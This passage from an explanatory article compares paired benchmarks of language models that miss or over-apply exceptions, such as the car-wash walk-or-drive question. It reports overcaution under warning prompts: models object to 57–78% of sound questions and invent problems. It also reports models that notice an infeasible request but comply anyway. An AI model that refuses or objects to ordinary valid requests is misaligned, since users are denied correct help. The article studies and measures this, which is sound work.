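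These results don't rule out prompting as a fix. Claude Opus 4.6 already answered every exceptional version correctly, so prompting could not improve its score there, and each kind of prompt was tested in only one wording. On HOB, listing the conditions raised GPT-5.4's score by 10.6 points on exceptional prompts and 12.1 points on ordinary ones. HOB's results may differ from these because its pairs are matched more loosely and its scoring is different.

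Even there, an overall score could be misleading. The corrective prompt was supposed to improve Llama 4 Scout's performance on the exceptional HOB prompts, but the share of these that the model got right in all ten attempts fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The share for all HOB prompts still rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, because the share for the ordinary ones rose from 28.4% to 58.2%.

Stating the relevant fact in the question worked better for the models that tended to miss it. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the exceptional versions rose from 80% to 97%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 92% to 97%. A user who knows the fact should therefore put it in the prompt, but this doesn't help a user who doesn't know there is an exception.

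### Graders make the same mistake

Researchers often use a language model to grade answers, and a grader can over-apply an exception too. CORE-100's developers had GPT-5.4 grade the same 480 responses under two sets of instructions. One set contained only the question, the right answer and the response, and GPT-5.4 made no mistakes with it. The other also named the requirement the pair was testing, such as the need for a vehicle at a drive-through.

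With that extra information, the grader still made no errors when the requirement applied, but on the ordinary versions it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. A study that graded both versions this way would report frequent over-application by models that had answered correctly.

### Warnings that make a model object

Asking a model more directly to look for exceptions can do much more harm than listing conditions did. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 120 questions that rest on a false assumption and 120 that do not. With an ordinary prompt, the model never challenged a false assumption. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of them but also objected to 57% of the sound questions. For example, it claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

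A test with only the false assumptions would have shown a rise in objections from 0 to 74%. Treating the two rates as pA and pR gives a selectivity of only 0.17. With the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% of faulty questions and 78% of sound ones.

Giving the warning selectively worked better. The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity to estimate whether a question was sound, and gave the warning only for the most doubtful 35% of questions. Qwen then objected to 41% of the false assumptions and 16% of the sound questions, a selectivity of 0.25. The probe requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

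Models do not always invent problems. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 400 matched pairs of requests for recommendations, with one valid request and one with a faulty premise in each pair. Only 0.55% of responses to valid requests wrongly reported a fault, while 49.45% of responses to faulty requests found the real one, so the main problem was missed faults. The contrast with CORE-100 is probably due to the form of the answer. A model that has to choose between walking and driving can give the exceptional answer as easily as the default one, but criticising a user's request takes an extra step.

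Telling the model what to do when there is no exception may also help. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026), a model rated the danger from official weather alerts. In 32 test cases there was no alert, so the right rating was "none". With a neutral prompt, the model reported some danger in 28 cases, nearly always "minor". Adding one sentence on how to treat an empty list of alerts cut this to 10. The full prompt of a working product produced no false alarms, and removing the same sentence from it caused only one false alarm. Other parts of that prompt must therefore have had a similar effect.

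The equivalent in the procedure proposed for Ceccaldi would be to tell the model to keep the usual answer if it finds no evidence against it. Nobody appears to have tested this on questions about people.

### Newer models

Models released since February do better on the original question, but not uniformly. In an undated poll by Opper, the company that published Wunderlich's test, GPT-5.5 said to drive because the car has to be at the car wash. In another undated Opper poll, *I Want to Wash My Car. The Car Wash Is 50 Meters*, 22 of 35 models chose "walk" and 12 chose "drive". Neither poll includes an ordinary trip, and the right answer to this question is now widely available online.

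*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 new requests. Each asks for something that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with the problem hidden among prices, distances and times. A model passes if it points out the problem and declines to make a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5%. Wu and colleagues selected questions that strong models, including these two, had got wrong, so these figures do not estimate everyday failure rates.

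In many of the failures, the model noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway. GPT-5.5 did this in 21.7% of its responses. Wu and colleagues took such responses from four other models and asked those models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. The models then identified the problem more than 90% of the time, so they had the knowledge but had not acted on it.

Three prompts that told the model to check whether the request was feasible, or warned that it might not be, substantially raised the scores of the two models that received them. The most open-ended prompt worked best, and the one that required an explicit verdict worked worst, perhaps because the models gave the verdict as a formality. But because every request in SaliTrap is impossible, a model that had become more likely to call any plan infeasible would also score higher. Only a test on a matching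 set of feasible requests could show whether this happened.

No published paired test appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They may well get nearly all of these questions right. But several of the older models were already close to perfect on CORE-100's exceptional versions, so the ordinary versions would be more informative in such a test.

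### How much over-application is too much?

Balanced accuracy gives exceptions and ordinary cases equal weight, but ordinary cases are much more common in use. If b is the base rate, a fix changes overall accuracy by

(1 − b) × (change in pA) − b × (change in pR).

At a base rate of 95%, as assumed for Italian-sounding names, a fix has to correct more than 19 percentage points of missed exceptions for every point of over-application it adds to raise overall accuracy. The prompt that made GPT-5.4 list conditions corrected 0.4 points of missed exceptions and added 4.9 points of over-application, so it would lower overall accuracy by about 4.6 points at that base rate. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's pA and slightly lowered its pR, so it would help at any base rate.

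Over-application probably does less harm in practice than CORE-100 suggests, because its ordinary questions closely resemble its exceptional ones. Most short trips do not involve a car wash or a drive-through window, and a model is less likely to imagine a requirement for those trips.

One kind of error can also be more harmful than the other. If a drug is dangerous for one patient in 20, missing an exception may kill someone, while a false alarm may lead only to a phone call to a pharmacist. A prompt that produces many false alarms could then be worth using. Choosing a prompt therefore requires both pA and pR, but a test made up only of exceptions measures just pA. MedEinst's paired patients provide part of pR, since a model has to keep the original diagnosis when the decisive detail is absent.

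The LECAT experiments suggest that training a model only on exceptions carries a similar risk. In the procedure for Ceccaldi, the step most likely to be over-applied is considering what might count against the default. A trial with an Italian actor should therefore count how often that step changes a correct "Italian" to something else.
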